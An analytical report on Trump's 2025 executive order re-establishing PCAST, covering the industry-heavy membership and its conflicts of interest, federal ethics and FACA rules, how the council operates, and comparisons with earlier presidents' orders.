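
University scientists held a majority, or close to it, on the two previous councils. Taylor counted 15 people who served on PCAST in Trump's first term. Eight were university scientists and seven came from industry. Only two of the seven were chief executives, and the other five were heads of research or chief technology officers. He found a similar pattern under Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden, when the industry members were usually senior technical people.

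Scientific American counted 13 members because it left out the chair in Trump's first term, but this makes almost no difference to the result.

| Council | Members counted | University scientists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's first term (Taylor) | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| Trump's first term (Scientific American) | 13 | 7 | 54% |
| Biden (Scientific American) | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Trump's second term, March 2026 | 13 | 1 | 8% |

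Scientific American counted 28 members on Biden's council without the chairs, but the minutes of an April 2024 meeting, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), list 28 with the three co-chairs included. The council had 30 members when Biden completed it in September 2021, according to AIP. By any of these counts, roughly two-thirds of the members were university scientists.

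Biden's council also included people from technology companies. Su sat on it, as did William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Other members included the mathematician Terence Tao, the astrophysicist Saul Perlmutter and the climate scientist Inez Fung. Two of the three co-chairs, according to a roster from PCAST, were professors: Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer at Caltech, and Maria Zuber, a geophysicist at MIT. One example of what changed is that Trump chose Nvidia's chief executive, where Biden had chosen its chief scientist. Both know the technology, but a chief executive is also responsible for the company's profits.

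Su and Dell were the only appointees with earlier experience of PCAST. Dell had served under George W. Bush.

The White House promised more appointments, which could have changed the balance. Nine seats were open in March 2026, and if Trump had given them all to academics, the council would have had ten university scientists among 22 outside members, or 45%. That share would still have been smaller than in his first term, but the number would have matched the minimum that Scientific American found on every council since 2001 except Trump's own, which was ten academic researchers. Bondi's appointment left eight open seats, so Trump could no longer reach ten unless a member left or he raised the limit.

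Evans was not surprised by the choices because, he said, presidents have usually picked members who reflect their priorities. He described this group's expertise as "narrowly focused on AI, quantum and nuclear fusion". AI and quantum science were the first two items on the administration's list of research priorities. On this view, the membership is better evidence than the order's text that Trump wanted a council centred on AI, although it doesn't show what officials will ask the members to study.

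### The charge that companies are advising on their own regulation

Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks corporate influence on the executive branch, makes the fullest case against the membership. Its *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (8 May 2026) argues that the council lets executives lobby the president directly, without lobbyists. Several of the interests the group listed are conflicts of interest, because a member's advice could change the value of something that member owns or runs. Scientific American had already reported that at least nine of the 13 members were billionaires, but wealth alone doesn't create such a conflict.

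Huang and Su, for example, would gain if the government loosened export controls on certain chip sales in China, and the council advises on national security. Their companies, Nvidia and AMD, agreed to give the government 25% of their revenue from those sales in exchange for export licences. Su also chairs the board of the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that favours narrow export controls and spent more than $2.6 million on lobbying in 2025.

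State regulation of AI is another question that PCAST might study, and Huang has taken a public position on it in line with his company's interests. On 3 December 2025, he urged lawmakers to oppose legislation that would let states regulate AI. Trump signed an order against burdensome state AI laws the following week, but the order had other supporters, and the timing doesn't prove that Huang caused it. Andreessen's firm has at least 125 investments in AI companies, including OpenAI. In 2025, he gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group that supports the AI industry.

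Members' companies also sell to the government, including the Department of Energy, which pays for the council. The department chose Dell and Nvidia in 2025 to develop a supercomputer for one of its research centres. Nvidia announced in October that it would build seven more AI supercomputers for the department, the largest of them with Oracle. The 1991 Act requires PCAST to review the funding and balance of federal computing research, and a recommendation to buy more advanced computers could bring business to four members' companies: Nvidia, AMD, Dell and Oracle.

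The energy members have similar ties. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who handles most of the president's duties for PCAST under FACA, sat on Oklo's board before joining the government. Oklo's lobbying spending rose from $520,000 in 2024 to more than $2.4 million in 2025. Google has invested in Commonwealth Fusion, and Google's parent company has agreed to buy 200 megawatts of power from Commonwealth's first commercial plant, so Brin and Mumgaard have a business connection. Oklo and Commonwealth Fusion both stand to gain if AI keeps raising demand for electricity.

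Ehrsam owns 4% of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to Revolving Door Project, and Andreessen sits on its board. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025, more than a year before either man joined the council. The Federal Trade Commission was still fighting Meta in court in 2026, having appealed its loss in an antitrust case over Meta's purchase of Instagram and WhatsApp.

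Sacks's financial interests have received the most attention. The Revolving Door Project cited a New York Times analysis that found 708 investments in technology companies in his financial disclosure, at least 449 of them in AI. He reported that he and Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded, had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency investments when he entered government. Craft's remaining holdings included the defence contractor Anduril and the AI coding company Replit, according to the group's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

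The group's case is uneven. It devoted much space to donations and dinners, which show that members are close to Trump but do not give them a financial stake in any recommendation. It also said the members lack technical expertise, which is plainly wrong about Su, Martinis, DeWitte and Mumgaard. Only six weeks after the appointments, the group treated it as obvious that the council would not produce rigorous analysis. Comparing the council's reports with what its members' companies had asked for would be a fair test of that prediction.

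### How Sacks and the White House defended the choices

Supporters defended the council's members by citing their achievements. In a post quoted by NTD, Sacks called them "thirteen of the world's most accomplished leaders in science and technology". Kratsios wrote that PCAST united "America's brightest minds", and OSTP used similar language in its release. The White House did not immediately respond to a request for comment from the reporter whose article Scientific American republished.

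These statements do not answer the complaint about conflicts, because an accomplished person can have a conflict too. Sacks's reason for keeping half his time for Silicon Valley, "staying on the cutting edge", suggests a better defence. AI changes quickly, and a few companies hold much of the knowledge about how to build and run the largest systems. A president who wants to know how much power the next data centres will need, or how soon a chip will be ready, has good reason to ask Huang or Su. PCAST also only advises, and everyone knows where its best-known members work, so the president can discount what they tell him.

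This defence is a strong argument for having some executives on the council, but it doesn't explain why they should make up nearly all of it. Earlier presidents learned about the industry from chief scientists and heads of research, and also had academic advisers who could dispute what a company told them. Martinis can do that on quantum computing, but none of the 13 was an independent AI researcher. The president may be able to discount Huang's advice on export controls, but he would find it harder to learn from this council what Huang had left out.

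### The ethics rules that apply to members

The order contains no rule on conflicts of interest, so any limits come from general federal law, and their strictness depends on a member's legal status. Outside members of federal advisory committees usually serve either as special government employees, who are expected to give the government their own independent judgement, or as "representatives", who speak for an outside group such as an industry. Conflict-of-interest law applies to special government employees but not to representatives, because representatives are invited to give their group's view. The order's wording, "distinguished individuals and representatives from sectors outside of the Federal Government", could cover both.

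The main rule for special government employees is a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, which bars them from taking part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that would affect their own finances or those of a company they work for or help to direct. Giving advice counts as taking part, so the rule applies even though the council has no power of its own. Regular officials face the same rule. The council's one optional government seat is for the Chief Technology Officer, and Trump's nominee for that post, Ethan Klein, promised to follow the rule in an ethics agreement that the Office of Government Ethics (2025) published.

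The rule has exceptions. A "particular matter" must focus on specific parties or on a distinct group, such as chip makers. A supercomputer contract qualifies, as would an export rule for AI chips, but a study of AI's effect on the whole workforce probably would not. Advisory committee members may also work on an industry-wide rule if their only conflict comes from their outside job and the rule would not affect their employer in some special way. That exception doesn't cover conflicts from owning shares, which matters a great deal for founders such as Zuckerberg, Dell and Huang.

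The official responsible for appointing an advisory committee member can also waive the rule by certifying in writing that the government's need for the person outweighs the conflict. Sacks received a waiver in his earlier job, on 5 March 2025, that let him work on certain digital-asset matters while he remained a partner at Craft Ventures. The memorandum, which the White House published, covered his work "as a special government employee", so it probably would not protect him in a different role.

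It is unclear whether Sacks is still a special government employee. In PYMNTS's *David Sacks Transitions From AI/Crypto Czar to Technology Advisory Committee Co-Chair*, he described that status as part of the administration's first year. If he no longer has it, the criminal conflict rule no longer applies to him, even though he still helps decide what the council studies. If he has it again as a member of PCAST, the rule still applies, and his days of council work count toward a new 130-day limit.

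The public knows less about the 13 outside members' finances than about Sacks's. Even Sacks did not have to disclose his assets publicly when he took the White House job, according to Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024), and special government employees on advisory committees normally file confidential reports. The Revolving Door Project cited a financial disclosure for Sacks but none for the 13, and it mentioned no waivers for them, though some may exist. Agencies must release waivers on request by law, so a journalist or a member of Congress could find out whether Huang, for example, has permission to advise on chip exports.

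## How the council works, from request to advice

The outside members bring most of the council's expertise, but the co-chairs control most of the steps from question to finished advice. Sections 3 to 5 of the 2025 order set out those steps. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which the order mentions in a single sentence, adds rules that are mainly about openness.

### How a request reaches the council

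The council must answer requests from the president, the co-chairs and the NSTC. Section 3 of the order, in the Federal Register, refers to "the Co-Chairs" together. It does not specify whether one of them may make a request alone, which would matter only if Kratsios and Sacks disagreed.

A president can also request advice from PCAST in another executive order. In his October 2023 order on AI, Biden asked PCAST for a report on AI's role in research on major global problems, according to the minutes of PCAST's meeting on 23 April 2024.

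The NSTC's route is not fully independent of OSTP. An NSTC charter allows it to seek private-sector advice from PCAST, but lists OSTP as the chair. The Congressional Research Service noted that in Trump's first term, the director of OSTP both managed the NSTC and co-chaired PCAST. Kratsios now directs OSTP, so a request from the NSTC is unlikely to reach the council without his knowledge.

The council does some work without a request, because the computing and nanotechnology laws require reviews at fixed intervals. Biden's council took up its review of the federal computing research programme at a public meeting on 1 November 2024, according to PCAST's *2024 meetings* (2024).

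Section 3 obliges the council to respond only to requests from the president or the co-chairs. Anyone else may write to it, including members of Congress and other parts of the White House, but it does not have to answer. The same applies to the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the Force asked for a report on AI risk, the council would have to respond only if the president or the co-chairs backed the request.

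### What members can start on their own

The council has a duty to advise the president even when he has not requested advice. For example, Martinis could propose a study of quantum computing, and the council could send the president advice based on it. The order has no rules on quorums or voting, so it does not specify how the council would adopt such advice.

Members can also consult people outside the council without permission, since the order requires the council to seek outside ideas. The council may set up standing subcommittees, temporary groups and technical advisory groups "in consultation with the Co-Chairs", so it must talk to them first but does not clearly need their consent. Section 4(c) mentions the members of these groups separately from the members of the council, which suggests that people outside the council can join them. A technical group could therefore include independent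 AI researchers, who were missing from the first 13 outside members Trump named to the council.

Members have much less control over evidence from inside the government, because only the co-chairs can use the order to request it from agencies. A member who wanted the Commerce Department's unpublished data on chip exports would have to persuade the co-chairs to ask for it. If they declined, the member could still write about chip exports using public sources.

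Classified work also depends on the co-chairs, who may request that members of the council or its smaller groups receive "security clearance and access determinations" under a 1995 order on classified information. A determination can go against the applicant, so a request does not guarantee access. A study of foreign military AI would probably need this access, and members without it could not check the evidence behind the most sensitive findings.

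Officials can also set the council's direction before members have a chance to. MLex's *Trump announces members of Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) carried the White House statement of 25 March, which both named the 13 members and gave the council its focus on workers. The order allows members to propose other subjects, but they would be adding to an agenda the White House had already begun.

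### Money and staff

The order requires the Department of Energy to fund the council but does not specify an amount. The best guide is the department's FACA charter for Trump's first council, *Advisory Committee Charter* (2019), which put the cost at $1,000,000 a year, including the equivalent of two staff. That would pay for meetings, travel and some drafting, but not much original research. A council with this budget has to rely on what its members already know, what agencies provide and what outsiders volunteer.

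The Department of Energy pays for PCAST, but OSTP runs it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress gave OSTP about $5.5 million a year from 2014 to 2020, so a million dollars from the Energy Department was a substantial addition. The minutes of PCAST's July 2024 meeting, under Biden, listed five staff and an intern, and the public wrote to them at a White House email address. If Kratsios, a co-chair of the council, has kept this arrangement, the people who organise its work and help draft its reports answer to him, which may give him more influence than any power in the order.

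Council members are unpaid but may claim travel expenses, including a daily allowance, on the same terms as other people who work for the government intermittently. The Department of Energy's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* describes a similar policy for the department's advisory committees in general. For most of the present members, the money is trivial and the main burden of serving is the time it takes.

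### What FACA requires in practice

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA, 5 U.S.C. Chapter 10) generally applies when a president sets up a committee to advise him and includes people who do not work for the federal government. Such a committee may not meet or take any action until it has filed a charter with the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees advisory committees. The Department of Energy refers readers to GSA's public FACA Database for details of its committees. The present council's charter should be listed there under the department's name.

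Trump's first council filed its charter on 15 November 2019, 24 days after he signed the order creating it. Much of the text repeated that order, but the Department of Energy added working rules. A government employee, called the designated federal officer, had to call or approve every meeting of the council and its subcommittees, write the agendas and attend. The officer could also adjourn a meeting in the public interest. This gave the government more control than the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires, since the act makes the officer approve a presidential committee's meetings but not its agendas.

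The charter also made the outside members special government employees. If the present council's charter does the same, the criminal conflict-of-interest rule applies to Huang, Zuckerberg and the others.

FACA also requires a committee's members to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and in relation to the committee's work. A council that advises on all of science and education needs a wider range of members than one that advises only on chip supply. Because Trump's first 13 appointees included only one university researcher, critics could challenge the council on this ground. It is unclear whether they would succeed, because courts have disagreed about whether a judge can apply so loose a standard. The Department of Energy chooses committee members partly to represent the "users, industries, and organizations" that a committee's work could directly affect. That supports including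 chip makers on a council that discusses chips, but also people who use AI at work or lose jobs to it.

Meetings must normally be open to the public, and the government must announce them in the Federal Register, usually at least 15 days ahead. Under the 2019 charter, the Secretary of Energy could close all or part of a meeting for reasons listed in 5 U.S.C. 552b(c), such as protecting classified information or companies' confidential commercial information. The commercial exception could matter a good deal to a council of chief executives, who might want to discuss unannounced products.

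Biden's council used the exception for classified information when it planned to meet him at the White House for about an hour in September 2023. The Federal Register notice, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2023), said that part of the meeting was likely to disclose national defence or foreign policy secrets. It appeared on 14 September, either the day of the meeting or the day before.

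### The paper trail of one meeting

Biden's council met by video on 11 July 2024. Three documents record the meeting: the Department of Energy's notice, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2024); PCAST's timetable, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Agenda* (2024); and the minutes.

| Date in 2024 | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A Department of Energy official signs the notice |
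| 28 June | PCAST updates the agenda |
| 2 July | The Federal Register publishes the notice |
| 3 July, noon | Deadline for registering to speak, or for sending comments that members could read before the meeting |
| 11 July | The council meets |
| 25 August | End of the 45 days in which the notice promised minutes |

The public had nine days' notice of the meeting instead of 15, which the Department of Energy attributed to "scheduling difficulties and members' availability". People who wanted to speak had about a day to register. Each could speak for two minutes, within a total of ten minutes for all speakers.

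The notice also gave the wrong starting time, noon. The agenda listed 10 a.m., and the minutes show that the meeting began then. Anyone who relied on the notice would have missed a whole panel on climate research and the first 25 minutes of the time set aside for a letter to the president about hiring scientists and engineers. PCAST had updated the agenda four days before the Federal Register published the notice, so the notice was already out of date, though it did direct readers to PCAST's website for changes.

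The minutes are much more useful because they list the members, staff and guest speakers and summarise what each person argued. Dan Arvizu presented a working group's findings and six recommendations on federal hiring. Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said government pay did not match the market for computer science and AI specialists. Vicki Sato asked whether agencies could drop many of their hiring requirements. Readers can use a record this detailed to compare what members urged with what their employers wanted, which would be especially useful for the present council.

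PCAST posted a notice, an agenda, minutes and written comments for each of its seven meetings in 2024, but its notices were often late. In September 2021, for example, the Department of Energy (2021) announced a meeting only four days ahead. The advance notice required by law was therefore less useful to the public than the records that followed. In February 2026, the Office of Representative Foushee complained that no recent public records showed the council's progress or membership, though Trump had not yet named any outside members.

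### How work in subcommittees can stay private

The Federal Advisory Committee Act's open-meeting rule covers the full council, but smaller groups do much of the drafting. Under General Services Administration regulations, the act's requirements generally do not apply to a subcommittee that reports to its parent committee instead of directly to a federal official. The parent committee must then consider the subcommittee's work in an open meeting and may not simply pass it on. Section 4(b) of the 2025 order closely fits this exception because subcommittees and technical groups give "preliminary information directly to the PCAST".

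Much of the council's work can happen out of public view, as it did with the AI report that Biden requested in October 2023. A working group led by the mathematician Terence Tao and the physicist Laura Greene prepared the report. Almost six months after the request, they presented it to the full council in a one-hour public meeting. According to PCAST's minutes, the members discussed the report and accepted it unanimously. The minutes mention no change to the text. After the vote, one member of the public spoke for two minutes.

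Fourteen members spoke in the public discussion, and several raised difficult points, such as how to keep shared AI models secure and check data for bias. But the report was already finished, and the public could not see which recommendations the working group had considered and dropped, or who had argued against them.

Drafting in private makes it easier for scientists to admit doubts and abandon weak ideas, and a group of five can write a better first draft than a council of 24. But it is harder to defend when the people drafting have a financial stake in the result. If the present council set up a group on chip exports that included Huang and Su, the group could discuss the options in private and bring only its preferred one to an open meeting.

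The 2019 charter provided some protection against this. It required the federal officer to attend subcommittee meetings as well as full council meetings, and subcommittee records were open to requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the main law on access to government documents. That law has exceptions for classified and commercial information, and requests can take a long time, so records might arrive after the president had acted on the advice.

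### Whether FACA applies to the council

Section 4(f) of the 2025 order gives the president's duties under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) to the Secretary of Energy "insofar as" the Act "may apply to the PCAST". Trump therefore did not concede that the Act applies. Biden's 2021 order used the same wording, so the phrase is not evidence that Trump planned a more secretive council.

The wording leaves open how far Congress can regulate the way a president gets advice. In 1989, the Supreme Court read FACA narrowly and so avoided deciding whether Congress could regulate the American Bar Association's advice on judicial nominees. PCAST is a more ordinary case because a president created it and its subject is science policy.

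In practice, officials have treated PCAST as a FACA committee. The Department of Energy said in its July 2024 notice that PCAST "operates under the provisions of FACA", even though Biden's order contained the same hedge. Trump's Executive Order 14354 of September 2025 cites FACA and lists the council among the committees it continues.

So the Act very probably applies, but the 2025 order leaves the administration free to argue that it does not. If it applies, Trump cannot remove the requirements for notice, open meetings and minutes by rewriting his order, because a statute outranks an executive order. If it does not, those practices are only habits that he could drop. The answer would also affect lawsuits, because Section 7 stops people from suing to enforce the order itself but cannot take away any right to sue that comes from an act of Congress.

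### What happens to finished advice

According to its charter, the first Trump council reported to the president at its meetings with him and through the director of OSTP. The 2025 order requires the council to advise the president but does not specify whether it must do so by letter, in a report or at a meeting. The advice is not binding on the president or any agency.

When a presidential committee such as PCAST issues a public report, FACA requires the president or someone acting for him to tell Congress within a year what he proposes to do about the recommendations, or why he will do nothing. The requirement is weak, because the Act sets no penalty for missing the deadline and the council's private advice does not trigger it.

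It has also become unclear who should write this reply. The 2025 order gave the president's FACA duties to the Secretary of Energy "except that of reporting to the Congress". Executive Order 14354 gives the secretary those duties without that exception, and it overrides "any other Executive Order" on this point. Read literally, it makes Energy Secretary Chris Wright responsible for explaining to Congress why Trump rejected the council's advice, for example on AI in schools. The 2019 charter gave the job to OSTP, which made more sense. The change is probably accidental, since the same clause covers all 22 committees in the order, whose subjects range from national monuments to HIV/AIDS.

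### When the council expires

The council's original two-year term would have ended on 23 January 2027, but Executive Order 14354 extended it to 30 September 2027. FACA ends most advisory committees after two years unless the government renews them, so presidents renew them in batches. Biden had signed a similar order exactly two years earlier, the White House's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees and Amendments to Other Executive Orders* (2023), which continued its committees until 30 September 2025. Trump's decision to extend the council almost 16 months before it was due to expire therefore does not show that he had a special interest in it. He was slow to choose members, appointing 13 people in March 2026, and the extension gives them 18 months to work instead of ten.

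The council's FACA charter has its own expiry date. Trump's first council was due to end on 22 October 2021, while its charter was due to lapse on 15 November, two years after filing. After consulting GSA, the Department of Energy renewed Biden's council in 2023 for two years, according to a Federal Register notice. The present council also needs both a current order and a current charter, and it could not lawfully meet under FACA if the charter lapsed first.

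Trump can extend the council again before 30 September 2027. Another two years would take it to September 2029, eight months after his term ends, although the next president could revoke the order on taking office.

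## How the order differs from those of earlier presidents

All six earlier orders establishing the council were revoked, and the next president could revoke the 2025 order too. But presidents have borrowed heavily from the orders they revoked. Most of the wording of Trump's January 2025 order comes from texts that Obama, Biden and Trump himself had signed since 2010.

| President and order | Most members | Chair | Policy subjects named | Roles under other laws | Support | Lifetime |
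|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush, 12700 (1990) | 13 at launch | APST | Science and technology in general | None | OSTP | To June 1991, then June 1993 |
| Clinton, 12882 (1993) | 16, then 19 | APST and one outside member | Science and technology in general | None | OSTP | Two years, continued three times |
| George W. Bush, 13226 (2001) | 25, then 45 | A federal official and one outside member | Science and technology policy in general | Nanotechnology from 2004, computing from 2005 | OSTP | Two years at first |
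| Obama, 13539 (2010) | 21 | APST and one or two outside members | Economy, energy, environment, public health, security | Both | OSTP, then Department of Energy | Two years at first |
| Trump, 13895 (2019) | 17 | Director of OSTP | Education, economy, workers, security | Both | Department of Energy | Two years |
| Biden, 14007 (2021) | 26, then 32 | APST and one or two outside members | Education, economy, workers, security, energy, environment, public health, racial equity | Both | Department of Energy | Two years, later continued to September 2025 |
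| Trump, 14177 (2025) | 24 | APST and Special Advisor for AI and Crypto | Education, economy, workers, security | Both | Department of Energy | Two years, later continued to September 2027 |

Trump's limit of 24 members is unlikely to keep out anyone he wants to appoint, because earlier presidents raised their limits when they wanted more people. Clinton added three seats in April 1994 by changing two numbers in his order, which is reproduced with its amendments in the White House's *President's Committee of Advisors on Science and Technology* (1993). George W. Bush added 20 by amendment (White House, 2005). Biden raised his limit from 26 to 32 in the White House's *Executive Order on Amending Executive Order 14007* (2021), signed the same month he completed a council of 30.

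Presidents have also been able to keep or revive a council past its expiry date. The elder Bush's council was due to end on 30 June 1991, and the White House's *Executive Order 12768* (1991) gave it two more years. Its authority then ran out five months into Clinton's presidency. Clinton revived it on 30 September 1993 with one sentence in an order about advisory committees, with a new end date in 1995. The Federal Register's *1990 George H.W. Bush Executive Orders* records that he revoked the original order less than eight weeks later, on 23 November, when he founded his own committee. If the present council lapsed in September 2027, a president could revive it the same way.

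Trump signed his 2025 order unusually early, three days after taking office. Biden took a week, Clinton ten months, and Trump 33 months in his first term. Obama left George W. Bush's order in place until April 2010. But signing early is weak evidence that a president needs advice early, since Trump then took 14 months to name any outside members, whereas Biden had a full council within eight months of signing.

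### What the 2025 order inherits

George H. W. Bush's council predates both of the laws that give PCAST extra roles, and Clinton's order was short. Later presidents added most of the provisions now in sections 2 to 5.

| Provision in the 2025 order | First appearance since 1993 |
|---|---|
| Two-year term, unpaid members, travel expenses | 1993 |
| Agencies supply information when the co-chairs ask for it | 2001 |
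| Role as the nanotechnology panel | 2004 |
| Role as the federal computing committee | 2005 |
| Duty to answer requests and to seek outside ideas, standing subcommittees, security clearances, advice to the NSTC on request | 2010 |
| Support from the Department of Energy | 2011 |
| AI and "technological dominance" in the purpose clause, education policy, "the American worker" | 2019 |
| Optional seat for the Chief Technology Officer, vice chairs, consultation with tribal governments | 2021 |
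| A chair for the AI adviser, the complaint about "ideological dogmas", biotechnology in the purpose clause | 2025 |

Trump's order draws more on Obama's *Executive Order 13539* than on any other earlier order. Clinton and George W. Bush had asked PCAST to help the NSTC involve the private sector in its work. Obama instead had PCAST advise the NSTC when asked, and every later order has kept that arrangement. He also added the duty to answer requests, which now gives the co-chairs much influence over what the council studies.

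Trump modeled the 2025 order most directly on Biden's *Executive Order on President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (White House, 2021). In section 3(b), he repeated Biden's list of people to consult, down to "State, local, and Tribal governments". His own 2019 order had left out tribes and foundations. He also kept the optional seat for the Chief Technology Officer, but reduced the maximum number of vice chairs from three to two. The office of vice chair dates back at least to 1990, when the cardiologist Bernadine Healy held it on the elder Bush's council.

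Apart from the list of policy subjects, the working provisions of the 2025 order differ from those of Biden's order in only a few places. Most of the changes replace "the Science Advisor" with "the Co-Chairs". The 2025 order is largely Biden's order with the subjects from Trump's 2019 order restored, a different pair of chairs and a new opening.

George W. Bush gave PCAST its two roles under other laws by amending his earlier order. The White House's *Executive Order 13349* (2004) added nanotechnology, a year after Congress called for a panel on it. In 2005 Bush also gave PCAST the work of a separate committee on information technology. That committee's remit included supercomputers, large networks and cybersecurity, according to NITRD, the office for federal computing research. Bush called PCAST the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee when it acted in this role. Obama changed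 "Information" to "Innovation", which kept the initials, and Trump used Obama's version in 2025.

Obama also moved PCAST's funding and administrative support to the Department of Energy, through a 2011 amendment to his original order, which had left the cost with OSTP. The present council therefore depends on a department that buys computers from its members' companies because of Obama's amendment, not because Trump arranged it to suit them.

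The doubt about whether the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) applies has a similar origin. Clinton wrote that his committee would be "established in compliance with" the Act. George W. Bush went further in the White House's *Executive Order 13226* (2001), citing the Act among the sources of his authority. Obama was the first of these presidents to hedge, with "Insofar as the Federal Advisory Committee Act, as amended … may apply", and Trump and Biden copied his wording.

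The confusion over who must report to Congress on the council's advice predates Trump's return. When Clinton continued several committees in 1995 and again in 1999, he delegated duties to agency heads but excluded the duty of reporting to Congress. Biden's *Executive Order 14109* (2023) left out that exception. The sentence Trump signed in September 2025, as the White House published it, is almost the same as Biden's. This makes it more likely that nobody intended to make the Secretary of Energy explain the president's decisions on science advice.

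Section 6 of the 2025 order contains one small mistake. It revokes Biden's PCAST order "as amended by Executive Order 14109", but that order only extended PCAST's duration, while changing the terms of two other advisory bodies. Section 6 omits the amendment that did change Biden's PCAST order, which raised the limit to 32 members. The mistake has no practical effect, because revoking an order also ends its amendments.

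### Technologies in the earlier orders

Both AI and technological dominance had appeared in a PCAST order before 2025. Trump's first order, the White House's 2019 *Executive Order on President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, opened by describing "artificial intelligence and quantum information science" as technologies "now on the horizon", and it also called for "American technological dominance".

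The 2025 order differs in tone from Trump's 2019 order. In 2019 he wrote that the way the country handled technologies such as AI would decide whether they "give rise to new American industries or challenge American values". In 2025 he wrote that they could "reshape the global balance of power" and called dominance "a national security imperative". He dropped the word "values", which had appeared twice in 2019, and added biotechnology. The 2019 text mentioned homes, hospitals and highways, so a council guided by it might have asked what AI should be allowed to do in a hospital or on a road, whereas the 2025 text points more towards asking whether another country is ahead.

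Clinton, George W. Bush, Obama and Biden did not single out AI or any other new technology in the orders founding their councils. The later orders mention nanotechnology and high-performance computing only because two laws required an advisory body. Biden asked his council for a report on AI more than two and a half years after founding it.

No president before 2025 had made an official responsible for a single technology a chair of PCAST. The nearest precedent is George W. Bush's 2005 amendment, which instead gave the council the duty of reviewing federal computing research and made room for members who could do it. Nextgov's *Bush names 14 new PCAST members* (2006) reported that one new member, Dan Reed of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, had served on the old information technology committee, and that members of both bodies had become more confident that the enlarged council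 would emphasise the subject. PCAST's co-chairman, Floyd Kvamme, said he meant to finish a careful review of the federal research programme by the end of that year.

Anyone could check in January 2007 whether Kvamme had done so. Trump's order leaves less to check because it gives the council no AI task, though it makes an AI official a co-chair.

### When outsiders shared the chair

George H. W. Bush put his science adviser, Bromley, in sole charge of the council. AIP reported in 1990 that Bush had promised during the 1988 campaign to give his science adviser the same status as his national security adviser and to attend a science committee's meetings with some regularity. Bromley received the rank of assistant to the president and could take part in Cabinet deliberations. This gave the council good access to the president through Bromley, but it had no leader apart from him.

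Clinton's 1993 order added a co-chair from outside the federal government, chosen by the president from among the members, to serve with the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology (APST). It also had the committee advise him "through the Assistant", a less direct channel than the elder Bush had advertised. The younger Bush kept the outside co-chair and the indirect channel, but his co-chair from government could be any federal official he designated, and the council's advice went "through the Official".

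Obama relaxed this. His council was to advise him "directly at its meetings with the President and also through the Science Advisor", and he allowed a second outside co-chair, so that outside co-chairs could outnumber the official one. Biden also allowed two outside co-chairs and, like Trump in 2019, let the council advise the president directly. Outsiders therefore had their strongest formal position under Obama and Biden.

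In 2019, Trump removed the outside co-chair and made the director of OSTP the sole chair. The 2025 order also has no outside co-chair, but it gives the council two chairs, both White House officials. The Senate must confirm the director of OSTP, whereas the president can fill both of the posts that the 2025 chairs hold without Senate confirmation. The Senate did confirm Kratsios, because he is also director of OSTP, but it did not vote on Sacks.

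Under both of Trump's orders, only government officials can ask agencies for information on the council's behalf, a power that outsiders shared under earlier presidents. Under Clinton, agencies had to give information to the committee as a whole. From 2001 they had to provide it when "the co-chairs" asked, and under George W. Bush, Obama and Biden, at least one co-chair came from outside government. That co-chair could press for data the White House would have preferred not to discuss, although an official shared the chair and could object.

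They did not lose the power to commission studies, because they had never had it. Obama's and Biden's councils had to answer requests from the president and the science adviser, and the outside co-chairs were not on that list. Nor did those co-chairs have the power to request security clearances. The person who gained from the 2025 wording was the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. Only the APST can fill the optional seat for the Chief Technology Officer, as under Biden, but the two co-chairs now share four roles that Biden had reserved for his science adviser:

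- asking the council for analysis or advice
- being consulted when it sets up subcommittees
- requesting clearances for its members
- picking its vice chairs

Having a co-chair who is helping to write the president's AI plan connects the council more closely with the people who make AI policy. This has some value because he knows which questions are still open, whereas outside experts can easily spend a year on a question that officials settled months earlier. But he also has a stake in the answers. If he told the president that a policy was failing, he would be criticising his own work or his colleagues', while a professor serving as co-chair could say the same and go back to her laboratory.

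The outside chair was not always an independent scientist, and none of the orders called for a scientist. Kvamme, who held the post under George W. Bush, was a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins Caufield & Byers. Sacks, also a venture capitalist, has a fairly similar background.

The 2025 order ties both co-chair positions to White House jobs, which makes Sacks's position unclear now that he has left his. The orders of Clinton, George W. Bush, Obama and Biden each let the president choose an outside member as co-chair, so under any of them Trump could have named Sacks co-chair after March 2026 without raising a legal question. In practice, the council may again have an outside co-chair, though one who had just spent a year making the administration's AI policy.

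### The list of policy subjects

Before 2010, PCAST orders did not list subjects that need scientific information. George W. Bush asked only for advice on "science and technology policy." Obama introduced the list, and later presidents revised it. Education is a partial exception in the comparison below, because Trump included it in the council's duty to advise, alongside science and technology, while Biden put it on the list.

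| Subject | Obama, 2010 | Trump, 2019 | Biden, 2021 | Trump, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | "the economy" | "the American economy" | "the economy" | "the American economy" |
| Workers | Not named | "the American worker" | "worker empowerment" | "the American worker" |
| Education | Not named | "education" | "education" | "education" |
| Energy | "energy" | Not named | "energy" | Not named |
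| Environment | "environment" | Not named | "the environment" | Not named |
| Public health | "public health" | Not named | "public health" | Not named |
| Security | "national and homeland security" | Same | Same | Same |
| Race | Not named | Not named | "racial equity" | Not named |
| Anything else | "other topics" | Same | Same | Same |

Trump kept the council's entire remit from his 2019 order. The two sentences of section 3(a), which contain the duties to advise and to inform, are identical in both orders. In 2026, OSTP announced that the council would concentrate on technology and the American workforce. The wording that supports this focus dates from 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so it is hard to read as a response to recent fears about AI and jobs.

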